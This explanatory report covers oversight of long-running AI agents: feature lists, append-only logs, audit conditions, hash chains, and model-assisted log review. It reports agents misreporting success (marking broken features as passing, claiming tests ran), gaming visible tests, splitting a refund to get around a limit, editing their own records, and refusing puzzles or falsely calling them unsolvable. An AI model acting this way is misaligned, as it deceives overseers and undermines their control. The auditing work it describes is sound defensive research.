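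For software, hidden tests play a similar role. They should combine features, as users will, and the agent shouldn't be able to read them. They can become less useful if developers keep sending the results back to the agent, because it can gradually fit its work to the tests. Park and Choi similarly warn that an agent could eventually work out their simulator's formula from the signup numbers. Making more tests visible doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

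The shop could check the refund with a short program that has read-only access to the payments database. The program would look up what the customer paid for the order, then confirm that there is exactly one refund, for that amount, with the status "paid". It should run before the agent writes to the customer, to catch a refund that the agent never requested or requested twice, and again a day or two later, to catch one that the bank has rejected. Until the money has arrived, the agent should write "I have requested your refund" instead of "refunded $245".

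## Structured state that carries work from one session to the next

A program that checks the shop's refunds two days later needs a list of the orders to look up, so the agent or its harness has to record each order when it requests the refund. Work that spans several sessions also depends on written records, because each new session starts with no information about earlier ones except what they recorded. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the shift before.

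### State, logs and summaries

Suppose an agent is building the shop a new website over many sessions, and customers must be able to cancel an order on it. The agent's files could record progress on that feature in any of these forms:

| Form | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Structured state | Feature: cancel an order. Passes: false. |
| Log | Session 3: test passed. Session 5: test passed. Session 7: test failed. |
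| Prose summary | "Cancellation mostly works, but there may be a problem since the discount codes went in." |

Structured state records the current status of the work, and a short script can use it to count the unfinished features. A log records how the work reached that point, but it keeps growing, and a reader has to work out the current status from it. A summary is short and can include things that don't fit in a field, such as a suspicion about the discount codes. But whoever writes it decides what to leave out, and readers can't recover the missing parts from the summary itself. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes how an agent's original goal loses detail as the agent summarises it and then summarises the summary.

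Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* recommends combining structured formats for test results and task status, free text for progress notes, and git for tracking the work. Git is a version-control program. Each time someone commits their work, it stores a version of the project's files that they can return to later.

### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading coding model at the time, couldn't build a good copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line request, even with compaction. It tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context partway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the model would see in a new session that a lot already worked and declare the job done.

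In the harness they published in November 2025, the first session expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, but builds none of them. For example, one feature is that the "New Chat" button creates a fresh conversation, and its steps include checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar. Every entry has a field called `passes`, which starts as false. The session also creates a file for progress notes and a script that starts the website, and it makes the first git commit.

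Each later session then follows roughly the same routine:

1. Read the progress notes, the git history and the feature list.
2. Start the website and check that the basics still work, for instance by sending a message and getting a reply.
3. Build the most important unfinished feature.
4. Test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Set `passes` to true, commit the work and update the notes.

The agent may change only the `passes` field in the list. As Osmani quotes the instructions, "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The engineers stored the list as JSON, a format with named fields, because the model was less likely to improperly change a JSON file than a Markdown one. These measures make tampering less likely but don't prevent it. A developer could enforce the rule with a short program that compares the list before and after each session and rejects changes to anything but the `passes`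 field.

The list makes it hard for the agent to declare the project finished too early, since it can see from 140 entries marked false what is still missing. Working on one feature at a time leaves less half-finished work behind, and the commits let the agent return to a version that worked. Testing the basic functions first stops the agent from adding features to a broken website.

But the agent still decides when to mark a feature as finished. Anthropic found that without explicit instructions, Claude would run tests on the code or send requests to the server, then mark a feature as finished even though it didn't work for a user. Browser testing helped a great deal, although the post gives no figures. Claude still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through its testing tool, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

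The list itself can also be wrong. If the agent leaves out a requirement in the first session, every later session will use the same incomplete list, and the agent can set all 200 marks to true without building what the user wanted.

### A separate evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* described a system in which the agent that builds the software no longer decides alone whether it passes. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and checks its database.

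The work is divided into sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree. They communicate through files. One sprint, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and sends the work back if any score is low.

Prithvi Rajasekaran, who built the harness, compared it with a single agent. Both used Opus 4.5 and started from the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games.

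| | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game, with some rough physics and a wall the player couldn't get past |

The evaluator caught specific faults, such as a fill tool that placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. But each setup was run only once, and the full harness also had a planner and cost 22 times as much, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

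Separating the roles wasn't enough to make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found genuine problems, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

When Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the whole application after each round of building. Building a music production program this way took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The three evaluations cost only $10.39 of that, but the two rounds of building after the first evaluation cost $42.77. In the first evaluation, the evaluator found, among other things, that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. Rajasekaran judged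 the evaluator unnecessary overhead for work that the newer model could already do reliably alone.

*LongHorizon-Harness* keeps the state of a task separate from its execution and verifies it independently. It raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score from 69.7% to 77.2% on TerminalBench 2.1, the set of command-line tasks on which Luo and colleagues tested agents' self-checks, and from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench. These gains come from the whole harness, so they don't show how much the separate state adds.

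Newer models need less help with continuity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended its work early as it neared its perceived context limit, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent from a handover file. Opus 4.5 did not do this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" on that model. The March harness could run a whole build as one continuous session with compaction. It still kept agreements in files, because an evaluator needs a record of what the generator agreed to do, even if the generator's context still contains it.

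### How an overwritten field loses evidence

In the shop's website project, the agent builds the cancellation feature in session 3 and sets `passes` to true. In session 7, it finds that the feature no longer works and sets the field back to false. The entry is now identical to the one from the first session, so in session 8 the agent can't tell from the list alone whether the feature broke or was never built, and it may rebuild it from scratch.

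An append-only record avoids this. Software may add entries to it but never change or remove old ones:

| Entry | Session | Commit | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | Added the feature "cancel an order" |
| 2 | 3 | A | Test passed |
| 3 | 5 | B | Test passed |
| 4 | 7 | C | Test failed |

A program finds the current state by replaying the events, starting with an empty list and applying each entry in order. The feature is added as not passed, becomes passed, stays passed, and then becomes not passed. The program can discard the result, called a view, and recompute it at any time. Replaying only recomputes the records, so a program that replays the log of a refund must not send the money again.

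Another view of the same events could list every feature whose latest test failed after an earlier one had passed. The agent in session 8 could then see that cancellation is broken rather than unbuilt. The commits also show that the fault entered after commit B and no later than commit C. If there are 16 commits in that range and the feature stayed broken once it broke, the agent can find the commit responsible with four tests by halving the range each time.

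Anthropic's November harness overwrites the `passes` field, but git keeps the earlier versions of the list that the agent committed. Someone could go through them and find when the mark changed. A change that the agent reversed before its next commit would leave no trace there, and the old marks still wouldn't show which test the agent had run. (Append-only is also just a rule for the software that writes the record. Protection against deliberate alteration takes more, such as hash chains and signatures.)

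Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on customers' behalf, keeps an append-only record of each session's events outside both the model's context and the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the record and resumes from the last event. The harness can also retrieve older events for the model, such as those just before a particular action, so details that a summary left out can be recovered.

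### Fifty-seven accepted cycles

Park and Choi based their record-keeping rules on the six-week deployment that preceded their signup experiment. An agent loop ran for 61 cycles on a consumer web service and judged cycles from its own transcript and analysis. A cycle counted as a success if it produced a new way of analysing the situation. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while recorded visits, signups, payments and search indexing stayed flat or at zero.

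The agent recognised that the service was stagnating, but that recognition could count as a new analysis and therefore as progress, so the loop could continue. After a separate verifier began to require real-world results, the agent shifted from analysis to releases in the next cycles.

This is a single anonymised case with no comparison group, and the criterion and the evaluator changed at the same time. Park and Choi present it as motivation for their experiment, not as proof of a cause. They also describe their storage rules as unvalidated design notes, because the experiment tested evaluators, not record-keeping.

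Under those rules, the system stores state only as append-only logs or as views computed from them. When the verifier rejects a cycle, it writes the rejection to a file that the next session must read before anything else. That session then measures the actual state of the service instead of relying on a saved summary. Park and Choi warn that a state file the agent can overwrite becomes a "lie generator", because the agent can change the record of past events to fit its current account.

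That danger is real, but append-only storage wouldn't have corrected the agent's 57 mistaken acceptances in this deployment. It would have preserved them, along with the evidence against them, such as a count of zero signups for each day.

### How a wrong entry misleads later sessions

A feature wrongly marked as not passed usually wastes some time, because a later session picks it up, tests it and finds that it works. But a feature wrongly marked as passed can go uncorrected until the end of the project, because sessions choose their work from the unfinished features.

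Later work may also build on the error. Suppose cancelling an order should return the item to stock but doesn't, and the agent has marked the feature as passed. In a later session, the agent may build a stock report, assume the cancellation code is correct, and adjust the report until the two agree. The report is then wrong too, and the agreement makes both look correct.

Marks can also go out of date. Suppose an agent builds 200 features, one per session, and each session has a 0.2% chance of breaking any given feature that already works. If nobody retests the older features, about 35 of the 200 will be broken at the end, even though every mark was correct when the agent set it. Anthropic's routine of testing the basics at the start of each session catches some of this damage, but only in the functions it covers.

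Tying each entry to evidence makes such errors easier to find. Along with "passes: true", the entry would include the commit the agent tested, the command it ran, the output and the time. A later session could repeat the test on the same version. A program could flag every pass that predates a change to the relevant code, and treat any pass without evidence as untested. The harness, rather than the model, should copy the output into the entry, because a model can write "14 tests passed" without running any.

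The evidence also has to fit the claim. When the real-world figures haven't changed, Park and Choi's verifier can accept a commit or a live web address as evidence of work. A commit shows that files changed, and a live address shows that a page exists, but neither shows that a customer can cancel an order. Test output is more relevant, but if the test checks only whether the cancel button appears, the output could be genuine and the feature still wrongly marked as working.

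The agent should therefore record the refund as "requested", with the payment service's reference number. The program that checks the payments database two days later can use that number to find the refund, then add a new entry, "paid" or "failed", with the database's reply.

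## What a log must contain, and how it is protected from alteration

Suppose the customer received the $245 refund, and a month later the shop's accountant asks whether the agent was allowed to issue it. The payments database shows that the money moved, but it doesn't contain the shop's rules or any approval from a manager. The accountant needs the log for that, and whether the answer is there depends on what the harness's developers decided in advance to record.

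### Five conditions for a usable log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a log must meet before a reviewer can reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did. Each condition corresponds to one question and has two measures.

| Condition | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary details recorded for each |
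| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the log; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Share of rules that a reviewer can decide from the log; delay between a violation and the moment the log reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
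| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

The measures come in pairs because one number can hide a serious gap. A log that names every action the refund agent took, but leaves out order numbers and amounts, scores 100% on the first measure without showing how much money moved. A log that covers nine of a run's ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

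Context can change the meaning of an action. Suppose the payment tool rejects a refund of $245 because it exceeds a limit of $200, and the agent then issues one refund of $150 and another of $95. If the log leaves out rejected requests, the accountant sees only two refunds within the limit and can't tell that the agent appears to have got around the rule.

Context also includes what the harness does to the text the model reads. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that a log of tool calls misses failures that occur when the harness moves information, for example when it compacts a conversation or saves something to long-term memory. They cite tests in which automatic summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Their harness records eight kinds of transfer. The record of a compaction lists which constraints the summary kept and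 which it dropped, so the shop could see that its spending limit had disappeared from the agent's context before the refund.

Shah and Kathrotia compared checks on a log of tool calls alone with checks on full records, using 240 runs, half of them with planted faults. The checks on tool calls caught 20 of the 120 faults, while the checks on full records caught 118. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean runs. The researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose, so 118 is close to a best case, but the experiment still shows how much a log of tool calls can leave out.

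Responsibility is harder to establish when several agents share a job. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user needs records from all three agents, linked by a shared identifier, to find out which one went wrong.

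Even a complete chain of delegation shows only who passed the task to whom. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log can show that a subagent sent a message, but not whether the message changed the outcome. Finding that out takes further work, such as replaying the run without the message.

The five conditions concern whether an action was permitted and who was behind it. None of them requires the task to have succeeded, so a refund that the customer's bank later rejects could meet all five. Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what score its log must reach, without guidance on how to choose it. They also haven't yet measured all five conditions on a single working system.

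### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. A reviewer who applies this rule to a log can conclude that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues call the third result undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable from a log if deciding it requires a certain field and that field is missing from every entry that could have held it.

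Their proof is short. By definition, a reviewer can decide a rule only if the relevant entries together contain every field it requires. If a required field is missing from every entry, it is also missing from the combined entries, so the reviewer can't decide the rule.

That result follows mostly from the definition, but comparing two runs shows more clearly why it holds. In one run, a manager approves the $245 refund. In the other, the agent issues it without asking anyone. If the log has no place to record approvals, both runs can leave exactly the same entries. No reader can then tell them apart from the log alone, as with the refund that the bank later rejected.

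If the log doesn't record approvals, recording more of everything else doesn't help. The shop could log the exact amounts and times of a million refunds, and the accountant still couldn't tell from the log whether a manager had approved the large ones, or check any other rule about approvals.

But it matters what counts as a required field. A $150 refund complies with the shop's rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the amount alone settles that case. Applied literally, the definition would call it undecidable, because the approval field is missing. It makes more sense to treat a field as required only when its value could change the verdict:

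| The log contains | $150 refund, no approval | $245 refund, approved | $245 refund, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts only | Complied | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Approvals only | Undecidable | Complied | Undecidable |
| Both | Complied | Complied | Violated |

A log must contain both fields to show a violation. A shop that logs only amounts could clear all its small refunds but could not identify a large one that broke the rule.

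Existing logs often lack information needed to check an agent's actions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers used a program to check agents' logs against rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program had to flag risky types of action instead, and it flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

The proposition applies to rules that a program can check. With a rule such as "don't reveal information that could identify the customer", a reviewer who has every field may still have to judge whether the agent complied.

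### Two logs of the same refund

The accountant can't settle the approval question from this log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00:03 | Look up order 5512. Result: paid, $245, not shipped |
| 10:00:06 | Cancel order 5512. Result: cancelled |
| 10:04:41 | Refund $245 for order 5512. Result: accepted |
| 10:04:45 | Message to customer: "We have approved your refund of $245" |

The agent may have spent the more than four minutes before the refund waiting for a manager, but a slow server could also explain the gap. The message mentions approval, but the agent could have written that after seeing "accepted" from the payment service.

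A log like this one would settle it:

| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:03 | Harness | Look up order 5512. Result: paid, $245, not shipped |
| 10:00:06 | Harness | Cancel order 5512. Result: cancelled |
| 10:00:09 | Harness | Request R1: refund $245 for order 5512. Rule: above $200 needs approval (version 3). Decision: wait |
| 10:04:38 | Approval system | Manager 7 approved R1: order 5512, $245, one use |
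| 10:04:41 | Harness | Sent R1 to payment service, first use of approval. Result: accepted, reference P9 |
| 10:04:42 | Payment service | P9: refund of $245 for order 5512, accepted |

The accountant can now see that the refund needed approval, that a manager approved this amount for this order, and that the approval came before the money moved. The entry at 10:04:41 also records that this was the approval's first use. Shah and Kathrotia recommend counting each approval's uses because an agent that retries a task, or resumes after a crash, may otherwise act on the same approval several times.

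The log includes the version number because the shop may have changed its limit since then. Kühlewind and Birkholz go further and propose a record for every change in an agent's permissions, so that an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

If nobody had approved the refund, the harness should have written "approval: none" in the entry. Without that, the accountant couldn't tell whether the refund was never approved or the approval was never recorded. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem for whole phases of a run. They suggest that markers at the start and end of each phase might solve it, but treat this as an open question.

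*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format under which a system must record a decision to block an action before the action would have run. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, every payment needs an entry for the decision beforehand and another for the result afterwards, because a single entry written after the payment could describe a check that never happened.

### Who wrote each entry

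The second log has entries from three sources, and an agent's own account would be a fourth. The agent's account is the weakest evidence of what happened. The harness's record of calls and results is better, and a record from the outside system that carried out the action is usually best.

| Writer | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | "I confirmed that the refund arrived" | What the agent claimed | The claim may be false |
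| Harness | Refund call, reply "accepted" | What the agent sent and received through its tools | Misses later events and anything done outside those tools |
| Outside system | Payment service's entry for P9 | What happened in that system | Usually lacks the agent's instructions and the shop's rules |

Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish links between entries by where they come from. Some come from the software that runs the agent, some from a person or model that studies the log later, and some from the agent itself, as when it cites a source for a claim. They call the agent's own links the weakest, because the cited source may not support the claim. They put a model's written reasoning in the same category, because it can leave out what led to an action.

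In the design by Kühlewind and Birkholz, outside services record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". If the harness logs a timeout and the payment service logs a completed refund, the accountant should rely on the payment service's record to determine whether the money was refunded.

The ranking applies only when two records disagree about the same fact. The payment service's records can't show whether a manager approved the refund, however reliable they are. A reviewer learns most by comparing records from writers who had no chance to coordinate.

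A harness can also miss some of an agent's actions. If the agent writes and runs a script that contacts the payment service, the harness may log only the command that started the script. Shah and Kathrotia treat these unlogged routes as an unsolved problem. They also require the log to be somewhere the agent can't write to, since an agent with full access to a machine could otherwise edit its own record. Sharif's draft allows agents to write their own entries in low-trust settings. In more demanding settings, it recommends that a separate component write them, such as a gateway that all the agents' requests pass through.

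Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that separating the writers doesn't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone who keeps a record colludes.

### Linking claims to evidence

Reviewers of a long run often start from one claim and want to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that maps an agent's claims to the log entries behind them. The tool runs alongside an unmodified agent, which in the paper is Codex.

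The tool first copies the transcript unchanged and uses ordinary code to index its messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups related entries, such as a command and its output, and adds an item for each artifact. An artifact is anything a reviewer can open later, such as a file, a plot or a saved table. The model also groups these items into phases of work and draws arrows between them, with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

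For the refund, an arrow labelled "produces" would run from the refund call to the reply "accepted, P9". If the agent later queried the refund's status, a "checked by" arrow would run from that reply to the query, and a "supports" arrow would run from the query's result, "paid", to the claim "refunded $245". The accountant would start at the claim, follow the arrows backwards and open the original entries. If the agent never ran the query, the only support on the map would be the reply "accepted".

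This depends on distinguishing what supports a claim from what influenced the agent to make it. The reply "accepted" may well have led the agent to write that the refund had arrived, but it was not evidence that it had. Wang and colleagues insist on this distinction, and LEDGER has a separate label, "informs", for a result that influenced a later step.

Kim and colleagues distinguish the indexed entries, which don't depend on a model's interpretation, from the groups and arrows, which do. An arrow labelled "supports" therefore deserves no more trust than a judge model's verdict. The reviewer can open the entries behind it and inspect the records of how the model built the map, but a missing arrow is harder to notice. Kim and colleagues illustrate the tool with a data analysis and a coding task, and two examples can't show how often arrows are wrong or missing.

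### Append-only storage, hash chains and signatures

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries, so a change to one breaks a link.
- Level 3: whoever writes the log also signs it, so outsiders can check it without trusting the system it came from.

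An administrator who can open the underlying files may be able to alter a log kept in append-only storage, but the next two levels make such changes detectable.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. SHA-256, the method in Sharif's draft, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

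In a hash chain, every entry stores the hash of the entire previous entry, including the hash stored there. Sharif's draft defines it like this:

stored hash in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1)

Before hashing each entry, the program puts it into a standard form so that differences in spacing or field order don't affect the hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it stores no previous hash.

In this example, a chain has three entries: "refund of $245 requested", "approval: none" and "refund of $245 issued". Someone later changes the second entry to "approval: manager 7". The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

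| | Original | Entry 2 changed | Chain rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of entry 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Hash stored in entry 2 | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Hash of entry 2 | a93b | **e417** | **e417** |
| Hash stored in entry 3 | a93b | a93b | **e417** |
| Hash of entry 3 | 50d2 | 50d2 | **1b68** |
| Links match? | Yes | No, entry 3 doesn't match entry 2 | Yes |

After the change, the second entry's hash is e417, but the third entry still stores a93b. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch, though they can't recover the original text from its hash.

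The forger can repair the link by updating the third entry, as in the last column. In a longer chain, they would have to update every later entry too, which takes a computer very little time. The rebuilt chain is consistent, so checking its links doesn't reveal the forgery.

A copy of the original final hash, 50d2, would expose the forgery, provided the forger can't access the copy. It would also reveal if someone had cut entries off the end, because the shorter chain would have a different final hash. It can't protect entries added after the copy was made, so if a shop saves the latest hash once a day, a forger could still change or remove up to a day's entries without being detected.

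In Sharif's draft, each session therefore ends with an entry containing a combined hash of the session, and the draft recommends storing that hash in a separate append-only system. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records with a transparency log, an append-only register that returns a receipt. Once the log has issued the receipt, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed in that form.

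Signatures make it harder to rebuild the chain after altering an entry. The component that writes the log signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key can't sign the altered entries. But if the shop holds the key, it can rebuild the chain and sign it again, so the signatures give a customer little protection in a dispute with the shop. Sharif recommends that an independent component sign the entries with its own key.

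None of these methods shows that an entry was true when it was written. If the harness recorded "approval: manager 7" when no manager had approved anything, the chain would preserve the false entry. An intact chain also does not show that the log is complete. If the harness never recorded a second refund, the chain would have no gap. Only a comparison with another record, such as the payment service's, could reveal either problem.

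Protecting a log later doesn't help with changes already made to it. Nian and colleagues note that someone could have altered an unprotected log before its owner signed it, so the signature covers only changes made afterwards.

Even these protections seem rare. Only two of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed had tamper-evident records, and Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection in descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they surveyed.

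### When the log is missing

Sometimes a reviewer does not have the complete log. An agent's report may have been copied into an email without the records behind it, or several companies may each hold only part of the log. Nian and colleagues experimented with a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signal in the words each agent writes. An auditor with the keys can later use the signal to estimate which agent wrote which part of a text.

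In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81–84%.

The results were much worse in a test that removed all the agents' identifiers. Attribution to the right agent fell to 21.5–24.5%, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. If that is ordinary accuracy, it is close to chance, which is 17–25% with four to six agents. The other methods scored far below chance, so the measure may be stricter, but 21.5–24.5% is still low for assigning blame.

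The method also has to be in place before the agents start writing, and it recovers only authorship. It might show that the refund agent wrote the message to the customer, but not whether a manager approved the refund. To check the approval, the accountant would do better to ask for the approval system's own records.

### Time and storage

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by AEGIS, their program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

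The 8.3 milliseconds cover the whole check, including sending the call to a separate service and applying the rules. Shah and Kathrotia measured logging alone in their harness, with medians of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per record, less than a hundredth of the AEGIS figure. Both teams tested their own software, and neither measured it under the load of a large business.

Their records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand of them needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily. These records mostly hold identifiers and hashes, and the full text of prompts and results takes additional space. Screenshots take much more, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for a thousand transfers. An auditor often needs them because the screen that the agent saw may no longer exist.

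### Private data and passwords

A log detailed enough to answer the accountant's questions will also contain a lot of information about the customer. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the shared identifiers that let an auditor follow a task across companies can also let those companies track the user. They suggest encrypting the identifiers so that only particular auditors can read them, or using different identifiers for each service.

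Another option is to log hashes instead of the data. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, and stores a tool call's parameters as a hash. The accountant couldn't read the refund amount, and so couldn't apply the $200 rule from the log alone. The shop would have to keep the parameters in a separate, restricted store, as the draft allows. The accountant could then hash the stored parameters and compare the result with the log to confirm that nobody had changed them.

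Hashing also protects short, predictable values less well than Sharif suggests. There are only 100,000 possible amounts from one cent to $1,000, so someone who knew the order number and the format of the call could hash every amount and see which one matched. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers and an encrypted or restricted store for full text. Nobody can test guesses against a keyed hash in this way without the secret key.

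Passwords and access keys are especially dangerous to log. If an agent opens a configuration file that contains a password, the harness may copy the password into the log. Everyone who can read the log can then use the password, and append-only storage makes it hard to remove. The harness should therefore strip out known secrets before it writes an entry, and the owner should replace any password that is still logged.

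Deleting an entry to remove personal data breaks the hash chain. Sharif's draft replaces the entry with a marker that gives the reason for the deletion and the original entry's hash. The next entry still matches that hash, so a reviewer can accept the break. But someone could remove an embarrassing entry and falsely cite a privacy request, so the shop should also record who asked for each deletion and who authorised it.

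### The EU AI Act and the proposed standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The Act probably doesn't class an agent that handles refunds for an online shop as high-risk. Sharif says the requirement applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so developers should check the current law before relying on that date.

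Sharif presents the draft's format as a way to meet Article 12, and recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for at least 12 months. The draft has no legal force. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in March 2026, aiming to make it a standard, but the IETF has not endorsed it. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

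The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is also an individual draft, which expires on 11 March 2027. Both drafts could still change a great deal. The first version of Sharif's format, for instance, did not require recording a blocked action before it would have run, so a log could follow the format without providing evidence that the block had worked.

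## Reading logs after a run

Someone responsible for thousands of agent runs can't read every transcript, because a single one may be longer than 10,000 words. Usually, people read a sample and a language model reads the rest. This works well when the model has a narrow question to answer and people have measured how often it answers wrongly. It works much less well for open questions, such as why a run failed.

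### From a question to labelled logs

Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for log analysis:

1. Decide what the analysis has to establish. It might be whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous.
2. Confirm that the logs contain everything needed to answer the question.
3. Write a rubric, which is a written procedure for deciding whether a log shows a certain behaviour, and compare the resulting labels with people's.
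4. Measure how the labels relate to success and failure, and don't claim that one caused the other without an experiment.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) follows one analysis from start to finish. Many of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Their agents had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents lacked the skill or something else had gone wrong.

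Reading some of the low-scoring runs revealed several in which the agent had declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A keyword search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more refusals but missed those phrased differently. The guide recommends that the runs chosen for reading include those that nearly hit a limit, those from tasks where repeated attempts gave different results, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have taken a shortcut.

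The researchers then wrote a rubric with four labels, from "no refusal" to "critical refusal", and had a model apply it to ten transcripts, then to ten more. At first, the model sometimes continued the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions. They also required the model to explain each label and cite the messages behind it, because models sometimes report content that isn't in a transcript, and a citation lets a person check quickly.

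Finally, a researcher labelled 400 samples by hand. The model chose the same label, out of four, 99.0% of the time, and its F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998. While reviewing these results, the researchers noticed that some agents had abandoned puzzles by claiming they were unsolvable. They added this to the definition of a refusal and checked the new labels against the same 400 samples. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on samples that weren't used to refine the rubric, because a rubric adjusted to fit 400 samples may fit new ones less well.

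A short program can answer some questions without a model. For example, if the shop's log records both amounts and approvals, the program can find every unapproved refund above $200. A model is more useful for questions such as whether a customer talked the agent into breaking the rules.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose the shop has logs of 10,000 runs, and in five of them the agent deleted customer records. One model flags 13 runs, three of which are real deletions. Another flags 205, including all five. The second model is the better choice here, even though only one in 41 of its flags is correct, because someone can read 205 flagged passages in a day or so and discard the false alarms, while nobody will look at the two deletions that the first model missed. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise anyone searching for rare, harmful acts to concentrate on avoiding misses.

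It is hard to show that a search has missed nothing. If 1% of the unflagged runs (about 100) contained a deletion, someone who read 300 unflagged runs at random would still have a 5% chance of finding none. Dubois and colleagues suggest testing the model on made-up examples when real ones are too rare. Another option is to run a broader search first, such as one for any deletion at all, and have people review the results.

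Estimating how common something is requires both error rates. Let *p* be the true share of runs with some behaviour, *s* the share of those that the model flags, and *f* the share of other runs that it flags by mistake. The share of all runs that it flags is then:

flagged = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the model flags 26% of runs, catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs, then 28% of all runs are real cases. Someone who checked only the flagged runs would find that 86% of the flags were right and might estimate the share of real cases at 22%, because that estimate leaves out the cases the model missed.

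### Flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to τ-Bench Airline, the airline part of τ-bench. They studied a demanding measure called pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five of five attempts, averaged over tasks. For one task with *n* recorded attempts, of which *c* succeeded, the estimate is:

pass^5 = C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5)

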